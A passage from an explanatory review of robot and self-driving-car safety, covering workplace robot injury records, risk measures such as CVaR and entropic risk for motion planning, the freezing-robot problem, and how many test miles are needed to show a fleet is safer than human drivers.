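Claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped, which is plausible, but they had no reliable employee counts to calculate rates. Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs in those two decades, and the pandemic closed factories for part of the spring of 2020, the study's last year. They also warn of rising claims in the service sector, but the rise was from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, which could easily be chance. A stronger finding is that 98 of the sector's 158 claims came from temporary agency workers in manufacturing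 settings. Like the forklift driver in Goseong, they may have known little about the machines around them.

More serious injuries appear in reports that employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries, in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

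| Study | Period | What it counts | Total | With mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | Deaths at work, United States | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries, reported to OSHA | 77 | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Compensation claims, Ohio | 1,076 | 64 (6%) |

The share of mobile robots varies a lot across the three studies, but the studies differ in place, period and severity, so the table can't show whether mobile robots are becoming more dangerous.

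### Were the Ohio robots collaborative?

In the Ohio study, 815 of the claims, about 76%, involved robotic arms in collaborative applications. This is only weak evidence that robots without fences cause most robot injuries.

The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences. They couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of all claims, or whether it had power in 33%. They identified only 336 robots as uncaged. Even if all 336 were among the 815 collaborative cases, at least 479 of those cases (59%) had no confirmation that the robot and the worker shared a space without a fence.

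The dates are also a problem, because arms built for collaborative work only began to sell in significant numbers after about 2008, yet the study starts in 2001 and claims were generally more common in the early years. The study's examples of collaborative applications were assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, but robots inside fences do all of these jobs too. The reviewers may often have classed a robot as collaborative because someone was working with it, for instance by loading parts. That would be a reasonable way to describe the job, but it is little evidence that the robot had the speed limits, force limits or sensors that a fenceless application needs.

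Short summaries can also lose the most important detail of an accident. In Layne's brief account of the 1984 death, the robot's arm struck the operator, but the original investigators found that the back of the robot had pinned him. They stressed this because workers tend to watch the arm and assume the area behind it is safe.

### What software tests would have missed

Most of the recorded deaths seem to have happened when a robot was left powered on near a person, often with a guard that was missing, incomplete or bypassed. Layne's figure of 32 deaths shows that powered movement was usually involved. The evidence about guards is weaker and comes mainly from individual investigations. Layne's study mentions a cell, cage or curtain in only about a quarter of cases and doesn't record whether it was in good order.

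Testing the robot's decision software would probably not have prevented these deaths. The 1984 robot seems to have followed its program correctly, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that it could detect people. A simulation with a person in the robot's path would have shown the robot hitting them, but that danger was already known, which is why the plant had a rail.

Other inexpensive tests would have been more useful. An engineer could try to get past the rail, or look for places where the robot could trap someone against a fixed object. At Goseong, someone could have put a dummy beside the pallet and asked a colleague at the reset button whether the area was clear. If the colleague couldn't see the dummy, the test would have shown that the plant needed a better view from the button, a sensor that blocks the restart, or stricter use of locks.

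This differs from the Tempe and San Francisco cases, where the software misjudged what was happening around the car. Layne recommends guarded areas, complete shutdown and lockout for traditional industrial robots, and the deaths on record support that advice. Simulating the robot's decisions alone would not address the main known way that such robots kill people.

### When robots leave the fence

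This conclusion is hard to apply to newer robots because many of them have no fence. A fence protects people even if the robot's software is wrong. Without one, people's safety usually depends partly on the software, so a perception error that would be harmless behind a fence can injure someone.

The historical record is a poor guide to that risk because most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots. NIOSH's extensive research on robot safety in the 1980s has a similar gap because it covered only robots kept apart from workers. In 2017, NIOSH set up a centre for robots that work near people.

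*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 death involving a driverless forklift that was not fenced off from workers. The forklift, at a water-bottling company in Washington State, detected an obstruction, stopped and sounded an alarm. A 45-year-old worker apparently went to remove a piece of plastic stuck to its forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work by itself and the forks came down on him.

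The manufacturer's instructions required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, so this was partly another case of power left on. The state investigators' published recommendations to employers covered written procedures, training and spot checks. But the vehicle's rule for restarting also contributed, because it allowed the vehicle to move when the sensor detected no obstacle, although the sensor couldn't detect anything under the forks. A similar failure occurred when Cruise's robotaxi set off again without having established where the injured woman was.

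A software test could have exposed the forklift's problem by checking that the forks never come down while a person is under them, and by varying where the person stands or kneels when the obstruction disappears. A test that only checked whether the vehicle stopped for people in front of it would have missed the danger.

Robots that work without fences need better tests of their perception and decisions. They also still need locks and emergency stops, because someone will always have to reach into the machine, for example to clear a jam.

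### Robots that people steer

Surgical robots belong to a different category because a surgeon usually steers the instruments and decides where to cut. Harm can come from the surgeon's choices or from a mechanical fault. The injury classification that Layne used puts surgical robots under the same code as many other kinds of medical equipment, and a census of deaths at work would not include patients.

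Some demolition robots are also moved by remote control. Schoonover and colleagues describe an operator who knocked the controller on his waist against the machine while moving a cable, which caused the machine to move and pin him against a wall. The machine made no autonomous decision, so a test of such decisions would not have revealed this hazard.

### What injury records miss

Records miss some injuries caused by robots, and even some deaths. The CDC's 1985 report called the die-casting death the first documented robot fatality in the United States, though a jury had awarded Williams's family $10 million less than two years before. Layne thinks that the later study also undercounts, because its search misses deaths whose descriptions don't use one of the search terms. The Ohio data leave out the self-employed and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably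 include some of the heaviest users of robots. Some workers also don't file claims, for instance because they fear retaliation.

Injury records include almost no near misses. The die-cast operator's colleagues had seen him beside the running robot before, but those visits were not in any injury record because he came out unhurt. A count of such visits would have alerted the company to the danger before he died. It would also have helped to show how often entering the area leads to injury, which can't be learned from the injuries alone.

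All three studies are about workers, so they also leave out people hurt at home, such as a child injured by a robot lawnmower. This omission will matter more if household robots become stronger and start to carry things or help people out of bed.

The records also don't include the injuries that robots prevent by taking over heavy or dangerous work. Suresh and colleagues cite German research that linked greater exposure to robots with a 5% decline in disability. A factory could have more robot accidents after automating a job but fewer injuries overall.

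The most serious gap is that none of the three studies has the data needed to compare the safety of real robots, which are the hours each robot ran and the hours people spent within its reach. The choice between these two measures can change which robot appears safer. Suppose a fenced robot runs for 6,000 hours a year, with people inside the fence for 60 of them, and a collaborative arm runs for 2,000 hours a year, always with someone beside it. If each injures one person per century, the collaborative arm causes three times as many injuries per hour of operation, but the fenced robot causes 33 times as many per hour that a person spends within reach.

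## Risk measures that give weight to rare, severe harm

Injury records cover past harm, but a car or robot choosing its next move has to consider harm that is unlikely to happen. It therefore needs a way to compare a small, certain loss with a tiny chance of a severe one.

A risk measure combines all the possible costs of a plan and their probabilities into one number, and the planning software picks the plan with the lowest number. Most robots use the average cost, but Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that passengers would be satisfied with a self-driving car that avoids crashes only on average. Judging each plan by its worst possible outcome is no better, since the car could then never drive at all. A risk-sensitive system works between these extremes by considering a plan's whole distribution of outcomes and giving extra weight to the worst ones.

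A risk measure can weight each failure by the severity of the harm, whereas the failure probability counts a scraped bumper and a death equally.

### Two plans, five measures

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. Plan A is to slow down, which always has a cost of 2. Plan B is to keep going, which has a cost of 1,000 if someone steps out, with probability 0.001, and 0 otherwise. *Z* denotes the cost.

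The expected cost weights the cost of each outcome ω by its probability:

E[*Z*] = Σ *p*(ω) *Z*(ω)

Plan A's expected cost is 2 and Plan B's is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so B is better on expected cost. A is better on the worst case, max *Z*, which is 2 for A and 1,000 for B. That would still be true if B's chance of hitting someone were one in a trillion.

Value at risk (VaR) is a cost that the plan rarely exceeds. For a tail fraction α, it is the smallest *z* that the plan has at most probability α of exceeding:

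VaR(*Z*) = min{ *z* : P(*Z* > *z*) ≤ α }

With α = 0.01 (the "99% VaR"), Plan A scores 2. Plan B has only a 0.001 chance of a cost above 0, so it scores 0 and ranks as the better plan under VaR. Its score would still be 0 if the crash had a cost of a billion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its general formula is:

CVaR(*Z*) = min over *z* of { *z* + E[max(*Z* − *z*, 0)] / α }

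For Plan B, the worst 1% of outcomes is the 0.1% in which the car hits someone and another 0.9% in which nothing happens. Their average is (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 0) / 0.01 = 100. Plan A still scores 2, so Plan A is better under CVaR. In the formula, the minimum for Plan B is at *z* = 0.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, also describes CVaR more intuitively as the mean cost when the cost is at least VaR. That works for smooth distributions but fails for Plan B. Plan B's VaR is 0 and every outcome costs at least 0, so the mean includes every outcome and equals the expected cost, 1. A car programmed with this shorthand would keep going.

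Entropic risk uses an exponential to make large costs count for much more than small ones:

*R*(*Z*) = (1/σ) ln E[exp(σ*Z*)]

The parameter σ sets the sensitivity to risk. For small σ, the result is roughly the mean plus σ/2 times the variance. Plan B scores 1.7 at σ = 0.001 and 314 at σ = 0.01, and the preferred plan changes at about σ = 0.0013.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
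| Expected cost | 2 | 1 | B |
| Worst case | 2 | 1,000 | A |
| VaR, α = 0.01 | 2 | 0 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 2 | 100 | A |
| Entropic risk, σ = 0.001 | 2 | 1.7 | B |
| Entropic risk, σ = 0.01 | 2 | 314 | A |

With a tail fraction of 1%, CVaR raises the weight of the crash from 0.001 to 0.1. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which uses CVaR to train driving software, gives the general rule for two outcomes. If the worse one has a probability *p* smaller than the tail fraction, its weight is *p* divided by that fraction. In the example, CVaR favours A for any tail fraction below one half, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 1%.

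The tail fraction only specifies which part of the distribution the planner evaluates, but people can easily misread it as a crash probability. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) warns that a risk tolerance of 5% does not mean that the system is under 5% risk.

### Axioms for a sensible measure

The five measures give two different answers, so engineers need a reason to prefer one measure to another. Banks had the same problem earlier. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone add two more properties and argue that robots should use measures with all six.

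They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner pay a deposit to cover whatever the robot might cost. The risk ρ(*Z*) is the size of the deposit, and the axioms are rules that a sensible agency would follow. The table also shows which measures break each rule, including mean-variance (the mean plus a multiple of the variance), which is popular in robotics.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for the deposit | Fails |
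|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If *Z* ≤ *Z*′ in every outcome, ρ(*Z*) ≤ ρ(*Z*′) | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit | Mean-variance |
| Translation invariance | ρ(*Z* + *c*) = ρ(*Z*) + *c* | A fixed fee raises the deposit by that fee | None |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(*kZ*) = *k*ρ(*Z*), for *k* ≥ 0 | Changing the currency changes only the units | Entropic, mean-variance |
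| Subadditivity | ρ(*Z* + *Z*′) ≤ ρ(*Z*) + ρ(*Z*′) | Two robots together need no more than two separate deposits | VaR, entropic, mean-variance |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(*Z* + *Z*′) = ρ(*Z*) + ρ(*Z*′), if the costs rise and fall together | Robots that fail together get no discount | Entropic, mean-variance |
| Law invariance | Same distribution, same ρ | Equal odds of equal costs need equal deposits | None |

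The first four are the coherence axioms. Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. Majumdar and Pavone list mean-variance as failing translation invariance too, but this seems to be a mistake, because adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and doesn't change the variance.

A risk measure that breaks these rules can lead to bad decisions. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under the same four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's penalties are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4, in the same order, so the first is never worse. But the first's penalties are more spread out, so their mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimizes this sum would therefore choose the second.

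VaR violates subadditivity when many small risks add up. Suppose a car follows Plan B on ten independent trips. The chance of at least one crash is just under 1%, so the 99% VaR of the total cost is still 0. An eleventh trip also has a VaR of 0 by itself, but it raises the chance of at least one crash to 1.09% and the VaR of the total cost to 1,000. A company that used VaR to approve trips one at a time would measure the risk of each trip as 0.

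Entropic risk can rank plans differently if the units of cost change but σ does not. At σ = 0.001, Plan B scores 1.7 and Plan A scores 2, so entropic risk favours Plan B. If someone restates the costs in units a tenth the size without changing σ, Plan B scores 3,137 and Plan A scores 20, so the car slows down. An engineer who copies a value of σ from another project therefore has to copy its cost scale too.

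The case for CVaR has influenced both banking regulation and robotics. Majumdar and Pavone report that the international committee that sets banking standards replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), on robots that cross rough ground, chooses CVaR explicitly because it is coherent.

Subadditivity is the most disputed axiom. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk. Similarly, two robots in one warehouse aisle can collide with each other. The cost of running both is then no longer *Z* + *Z*′, so the example does not refute the axiom, but a coherent measure gives no assurance that adding a robot is safe unless someone has included the new collisions in the costs. Majumdar and Pavone themselves wonder whether subadditivity and comonotone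 additivity make sense for low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid's torso upright while it looks at a target, because the robot can't do the two tasks separately.

CVaR can also give inconsistent answers when a robot makes decisions in sequence. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of ending up in either of two corridors. The first always results in 10 units of harm. The second results in 20, 0 or 0, with equal probability. Over the worst two-thirds of outcomes, CVaR is 10 in each corridor, so a robot with a risk limit of 10 would accept either one. Before it sets out, however, the worst two-thirds consists of the 20, with probability 1/6, and the 10, with probability 1/2, for an average of 12.5. The robot would therefore reject the trip, even though it would accept either corridor once it got there.

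To fix this, Majumdar and Pavone apply the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. Each corridor then counts as 10, and so does the trip. However, a CVaR nested inside other CVaRs is hard to explain to a regulator.

### How planners use a risk measure

*RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes driving software that proposes several paths and generates several possible futures for the scene. For each path in each future, it predicts the long-run outcome and scores it, with higher scores for better outcomes. It then calculates each path's average score and the average of its worst scores, which is CVaR applied to the low end. It ranks the paths by combining both averages with a penalty for scores that vary a lot between futures.

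In an example with 20 possible futures, keeping speed scores 1 in nineteen of them and 0 in the one where a pedestrian steps out, while slowing down always scores 0.9. Keeping speed has the higher average score, 0.95 against 0.9. With a tail fraction of 10%, the tail average includes only the two worst scores for each action, and slowing down does better on this measure, 0.9 against 0.5.

A risk score has to reflect how bad an outcome is. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) penalizes a driving plan by how far the car's clearance falls short of a required distance, then takes the CVaR of that shortfall over sampled futures. A plan that might fall short by a metre therefore scores worse than one that might fall short by a centimetre.

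In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) tested a similar planner on simulated robots among moving obstacles. They were concerned that a robot might enter a gap that is about to close. Their planner keeps a short list of guesses about how each obstacle moves, such as standing still, yielding or moving aggressively, and gives more weight to guesses that have recently predicted well. It samples futures from these guesses and tries each possible command, a combination of speed and turn, in every future. It scores each command by its average progress minus λ times the CVaR of the danger, where λ sets how heavily danger counts against progress. A separate safety filter then checks the chosen command against the obstacles' current positions and speeds, and can replace it.

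Each version of the planner had 60 runs through bottlenecks built to produce this kind of failure. The full planner reached the goal every time without a collision. A version with the same filter that used average danger instead of the tail had one collision. With CVaR but no filter, the robot reached the goal in only 11 runs, collided in 28 and ran out of time in 21. The safety filter mattered far more than the choice between the average and the tail. A difference of one collision in 60 runs could be chance. The full planner also took about half a second per decision, in which time a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel half a metre. On a public benchmark that Han and Zhu had not designed, two older planners did better.

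A robot among people is harder to plan for because people react to it. Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, combined entropic risk with a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will go. Ten times a second, their planner takes these steps:

1. The network generates 30 possible futures for the people nearby, each 4.8 seconds long.
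2. The planner tries 17 basic movements in every future. Each future's cost depends on how far the robot strays from its intended path and how close it comes to people.
3. It calculates the entropic risk of each movement across the 30 futures and picks the lowest.
4. It looks for a brief change to that movement that would lower the risk further, and the robot carries out the result.

Nishimura and colleagues first ran the planner in replays of real pedestrian recordings, 100 times per scene. They compared σ = 0, which gives the expected cost, with σ = 1, which makes the robot risk-sensitive. With σ = 1, the robot's smallest distance from a person varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation 11%, 12% and 24% lower in the three scenes. The robot's behaviour was therefore more predictable, but this alone does not show that it hit fewer people.

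In a simpler simulation with one person on a crossing course, the robot yielded more often as σ rose. Making the collision penalty higher or wider kept the robot further away but had no consistent effect on whether it yielded. This is a practical reason to have a separate risk setting, since an engineer who only raises the penalty may get a robot that keeps slightly more distance but still cuts in front of people.

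They then tested a real robot in a room with five people, doing five runs for each of four settings. When the prediction network ignored the robot's own plans, the robot was unsafe at σ = 0 and too cautious at σ = 1. When the network predicted how people would respond to each of its movements, there were no collisions at either value, and σ = 1 performed best on average. Ten runs without a collision are very little evidence of safety, but the experiment suggests that the model of people's reactions matters at least as much as the risk measure.

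### Putting harm and delay on one scale

All these planners add harm to delay or lost progress, which requires an exchange rate between them. Majumdar and Pavone make this explicit in their starting axiom that all costs are in money. That suits the deposit they imagine and might suit insurance, but putting a price on a death is a moral judgement, and nobody can compensate the person who died.

The choice of risk measure is part of the same judgement, although it looks technical. In the two-plan example, a car that minimises expected cost slows down only if the cost of hitting someone is more than 2,000, which is a thousand times the cost of slowing down. With CVaR over the worst 1%, the threshold is 20. Switching from expected cost to CVaR therefore has the same effect on this decision as multiplying the cost of hitting someone by 100.

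A single total also hides who bears each loss. In the example, the passenger saves time if the car doesn't slow down, but the pedestrian risks being injured. The passenger might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash to save time, but the pedestrian hasn't agreed to that risk.

Defenders of a common scale can reply that any car that moves at all is already trading safety for speed, and that writing down the price at least lets others criticise it. This is a good reply, though it doesn't show that the designer should be the one to set the price. An alternative is to limit the risk of harm and minimise delay within that limit:

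minimise E[delay], subject to CVaR(harm) ≤ limit

The limit is still a moral choice and requires a way to compare a broken leg with a death. But a regulator could set and check it without deciding how many minutes of delay a life is worth. Surveys of how much risk the public accepts could inform the limit.

### When caution stops the robot

A planner that gives enough weight to bad outcomes may rate every path forward as too dangerous. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. In a complicated enough crowd, the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres, even where a person would walk through easily.

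A planner that avoids every place where a pedestrian might plausibly be can freeze in a crowd because it has no free path. Suppose the area to avoid around each pedestrian is a circle whose radius starts at half a metre and grows by half a metre per second. After two seconds, each circle covers about 7 m². With one person per square metre, the circles would cover the floor several times over. A more risk-sensitive planner uses larger circles and freezes sooner.

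This seems to be roughly what happened in Nishimura and colleagues' busiest scene, with 36 to 54 pedestrians at any moment, where the robot could not get near its goal at σ = 1. At that setting, with 30 sampled futures, entropic risk is at most 3.4 (the natural logarithm of 30) below the cost of the worst sample. That gap is small compared with their collision penalty, which could reach 100 per person for each second of contact, so the robot was planning for almost the worst future it had sampled.

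According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of everyone's path, because its planner has no model of cooperation. People get through crowds because others make room for them, but a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed doesn't account for this.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a planner that models cooperation between people and the robot. Over about three months, they had a robot cross 6 m of busy university cafeteria floor at lunchtime, completing 488 of about 800 attempted runs. The robot wore a sun hat to make it easier to notice. Near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner with no model of cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often. An operator stayed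 within a few metres during every run, which probably affected how people moved.

The results show that a better model of people can make a robot both safer and less timid. But a robot that relies on others to step aside risks a collision when someone doesn't, perhaps because they are looking at a phone or can't see the robot. Its planner needs to keep the option of stopping until the person actually moves.

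*Beyond Omakase* (2025), on guide robots for blind people, calls freezing an ongoing challenge and explores giving the user more control when it happens. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot to keep moving in dense crowds, partly by reducing the penalty for closeness as more people surround it. In their densest test, with 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m space, the robot reached its goal in more than 98% of runs and was stationary less than 1% of the time. But it got there without touching anyone in only 86% of runs, so it hit someone on the way in roughly one run in eight. A standard geometric planner, which knew everyone's exact position and velocity, reached the goal without contact in 75% of runs and froze more often. The trained robot's collision rate would still be too high for a place like a hospital corridor.

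For cars, *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes the related point that demanding zero risk at every step may leave the software with no permissible action. The framework therefore allows a small amount of risk at each step, but penalises and caps it. This keeps the car moving, though some risk remains.

Stopping is also more dangerous on a road than in a cafeteria, because the car behind may not stop in time. The planner should therefore include a rear-end crash among the possible outcomes. Suppose that braking hard for a possible pedestrian has a 1% chance of causing such a crash, with a harm of 150. The CVaR over the worst 1% is then 150 for braking hard and 100 for keeping going, so the planner should look for something gentler, such as Plan A. If the planner leaves out the following car, it counts no harm from braking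 hard, and a risk-sensitive car will do it too often. Excessive braking may therefore come from an incomplete list of harms rather than from the risk measure.

### When the tail estimate is wrong

Every number in the two-plan example depends on the probability of 0.001. In a real planner that figure comes from a model of how people behave, and such models are usually least reliable for rare behaviour because they have few examples of it to learn from.

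Coherent measures offer some protection against errors in the model's probabilities. Akella and colleagues explain that any coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over a set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 1%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as in the model. Plan B's score of 100 is therefore also its expected cost if pedestrians step out 100 times as often as predicted. Akella and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, entropic value at risk, which allows larger departures from the model and gives Plan B a score of about 748 at the same tail fraction.

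This protection fails completely for an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, since a hundred times zero is still zero. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe never predicted that the woman pushing a bicycle would cross the road. Replacing expected cost with CVaR would not have helped, because the collision was not among the outcomes that the software predicted.

A planner that works from samples can also miss an outcome that its model allows, because it considers only the futures it draws. With 30 samples, a one-in-a-thousand event appears in about 3% of planning rounds. In the other 97%, Plan B causes no harm in any sampled future, so it scores best on every risk measure. Fast replanning gives the software more chances to draw the event, but a car that brakes in one round out of thirty and then releases the brakes is not much safer.

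Recent driving research tries to handle unreliable models in two ways. One is to plan for a range of distributions around the estimated one, as *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) and *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) do. The other is to add a safety margin of σ/ε to the CVaR constraint, where σ here reflects how far the true distribution may be from the data and ε is the tail fraction. If σ is 1 cm, the margin is 20 cm at a tail fraction of 5% and 1 m at 1%. Engineers who distrust their model and also care about very rare events soon need margins large enough to bring back the freezing problem.

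The other way is to check predictions against what happened. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) estimates how much clearance a path will leave, either from one predicted future or from the CVaR over many, and calibrates the estimate with observed outcomes. This can correct a planner that is regularly too optimistic. It helps less with behaviour missing from the calibration data, and data for very rare events take a long time to collect.

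A risk-sensitive planner therefore still needs testing, with disturbances that do not all come from its own prediction model. If that model assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the planner will pass in a simulator built on it without being tested on anyone crossing elsewhere. Testers need pedestrian behaviour from another source, such as recordings from other cities, accident reports or a search for movements the planner handles badly. They should also compare the planner's predicted risk with how often things go wrong in the test, because a car that avoids every collision while badly underestimating its risk may only have been lucky.

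## How much evidence a rare failure demands

When failures are rare, it is hard to tell whether a car's spotless record is due to safety or luck. Road crashes in the United States kill about one person per 100 million miles (160 million km) of driving. A fleet with three times that death rate would still have about an even chance of covering 20 million miles without a death.

### Miles without a death

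Suppose that a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, and that the rate is the same on every mile regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* needs a distance that a fleet with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives

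*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. It uses the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The required distance is 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

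A fleet has to drive further to show that it matches human drivers as they become safer, so the latest fatality rate requires slightly more miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which requires 294 million miles. Part of the drop may be seasonal, because the rate was 1.05 in the first half of 2025 and NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 for that whole year, which requires 272 million. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit organisation, keeps its own count, and its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026, which requires 267 million.

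The 95% means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 19 times out of 20, not that a fleet which passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Safer fleets often fail too. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death, the tester needs 435 million miles in total to make the same claim, and after two deaths 578 million.

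### Showing an improvement

It takes much more driving to show that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers. Suppose a fleet is 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 10.9 deaths and the fleet about 8.7. The gap is 2.2 deaths, but the fleet's count typically varies by about 3 (the square root of 8.7) by chance, so a billion miles isn't enough to show that the fleet is safer.

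The gap grows in proportion to the distance, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. With enough driving, the gap therefore becomes visible. If *H* is the human rate and *A* is the fractional improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² *H*)

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, a gap of two and a half times the typical chance variation. Because the formula divides by *A*², smaller improvements take far more miles to show. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars.

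*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares RAND's work with estimates from two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, and criticises all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism matters most for large improvements. For a fleet twice as safe as human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 1.1 billion test miles, with about six deaths expected. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, requires 1.8 billion. For a 20% improvement, where the test would include about 99 deaths, the normal approximation is much more accurate.

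Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles, which a large commercial fleet can cover. However, fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths, because a car could avoid most low-speed collisions and still fail to detect a lorry crossing a fast road.

Even these figures are optimistic, as Kalra and Paddock point out, because they treat the human rate as a known constant. The fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. The national rate also includes motorcycles, which had about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. A fair benchmark for a fleet of city taxis would use human drivers on comparable roads, but the rate for one city is less certain than the national rate.

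### What prior knowledge can save

Engineers usually know something about a car before its road tests begin. They may have reviewed the design, run simulations and proved that a simple backup system can stop the car. The failure-free formula leaves out this evidence. Bayesian statistics can include it in the prior, a probability distribution over possible death rates that engineers update as the miles accumulate.

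The difficulty is that when the test produces no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only a few beliefs and then use the least favourable prior that fits them. In their main example, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, which is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. In the worst case, the car either just meets the goal or is only just worse than the human rate *p*, so that a death-free test has the least chance of exposing it. For 95% confidence after no deaths, their result simplifies to

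*n* = ln(19 (1 − θ) / θ) / (*p* − ε)

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles, and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. At 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor had the required confidence before testing.

The reduction in required testing therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks were free of safety faults, and relying on backup systems simple enough to verify. This is sensible for the nuclear protection systems on which researchers developed the method. It is harder for cars, since nobody has a long record of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Uber's and Cruise's cars also failed while working as designed, so checking a design against its own requirements would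 have been weak evidence about those crashes.

Prior confidence also helps little after a death. If the fleet in the example has one death, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the assessor allows for a nearly perfect car, with as few as one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so in the worst case a single death is strong evidence that the car is not nearly perfect. Zhao and colleagues consider this strictness to be in the interest of public safety. A company could reduce the requirement by justifying more detailed beliefs, for instance about how likely a nearly perfect car is.

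### Updates and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new areas. If companies took the strictest approach and restarted the count after every change, a fleet that needs 12.5 years to complete its test would never finish. The most generous approach would be to count all the old miles in full, but an update that fixes ten faults can introduce a worse one.

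Zhao and colleagues work out a compromise based on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and with 80% confidence about 170 million.

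The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the old version started with a 90% prior belief that it met the engineering goal, while the new version has only an 80% chance of being as good as its predecessor. An assessor who also used direct evidence about the new version, such as a fresh verification of its backup system, could do better.

The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another. Seventy million miles driven in dry weather are little evidence of safety on ice, so a company that wants to count them as evidence in a new city has to show that the old and new operating conditions are similar in relevant ways. Trends in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, are a poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues consider them useful for planning tests but not for making safety claims.

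### The same barrier in simulation

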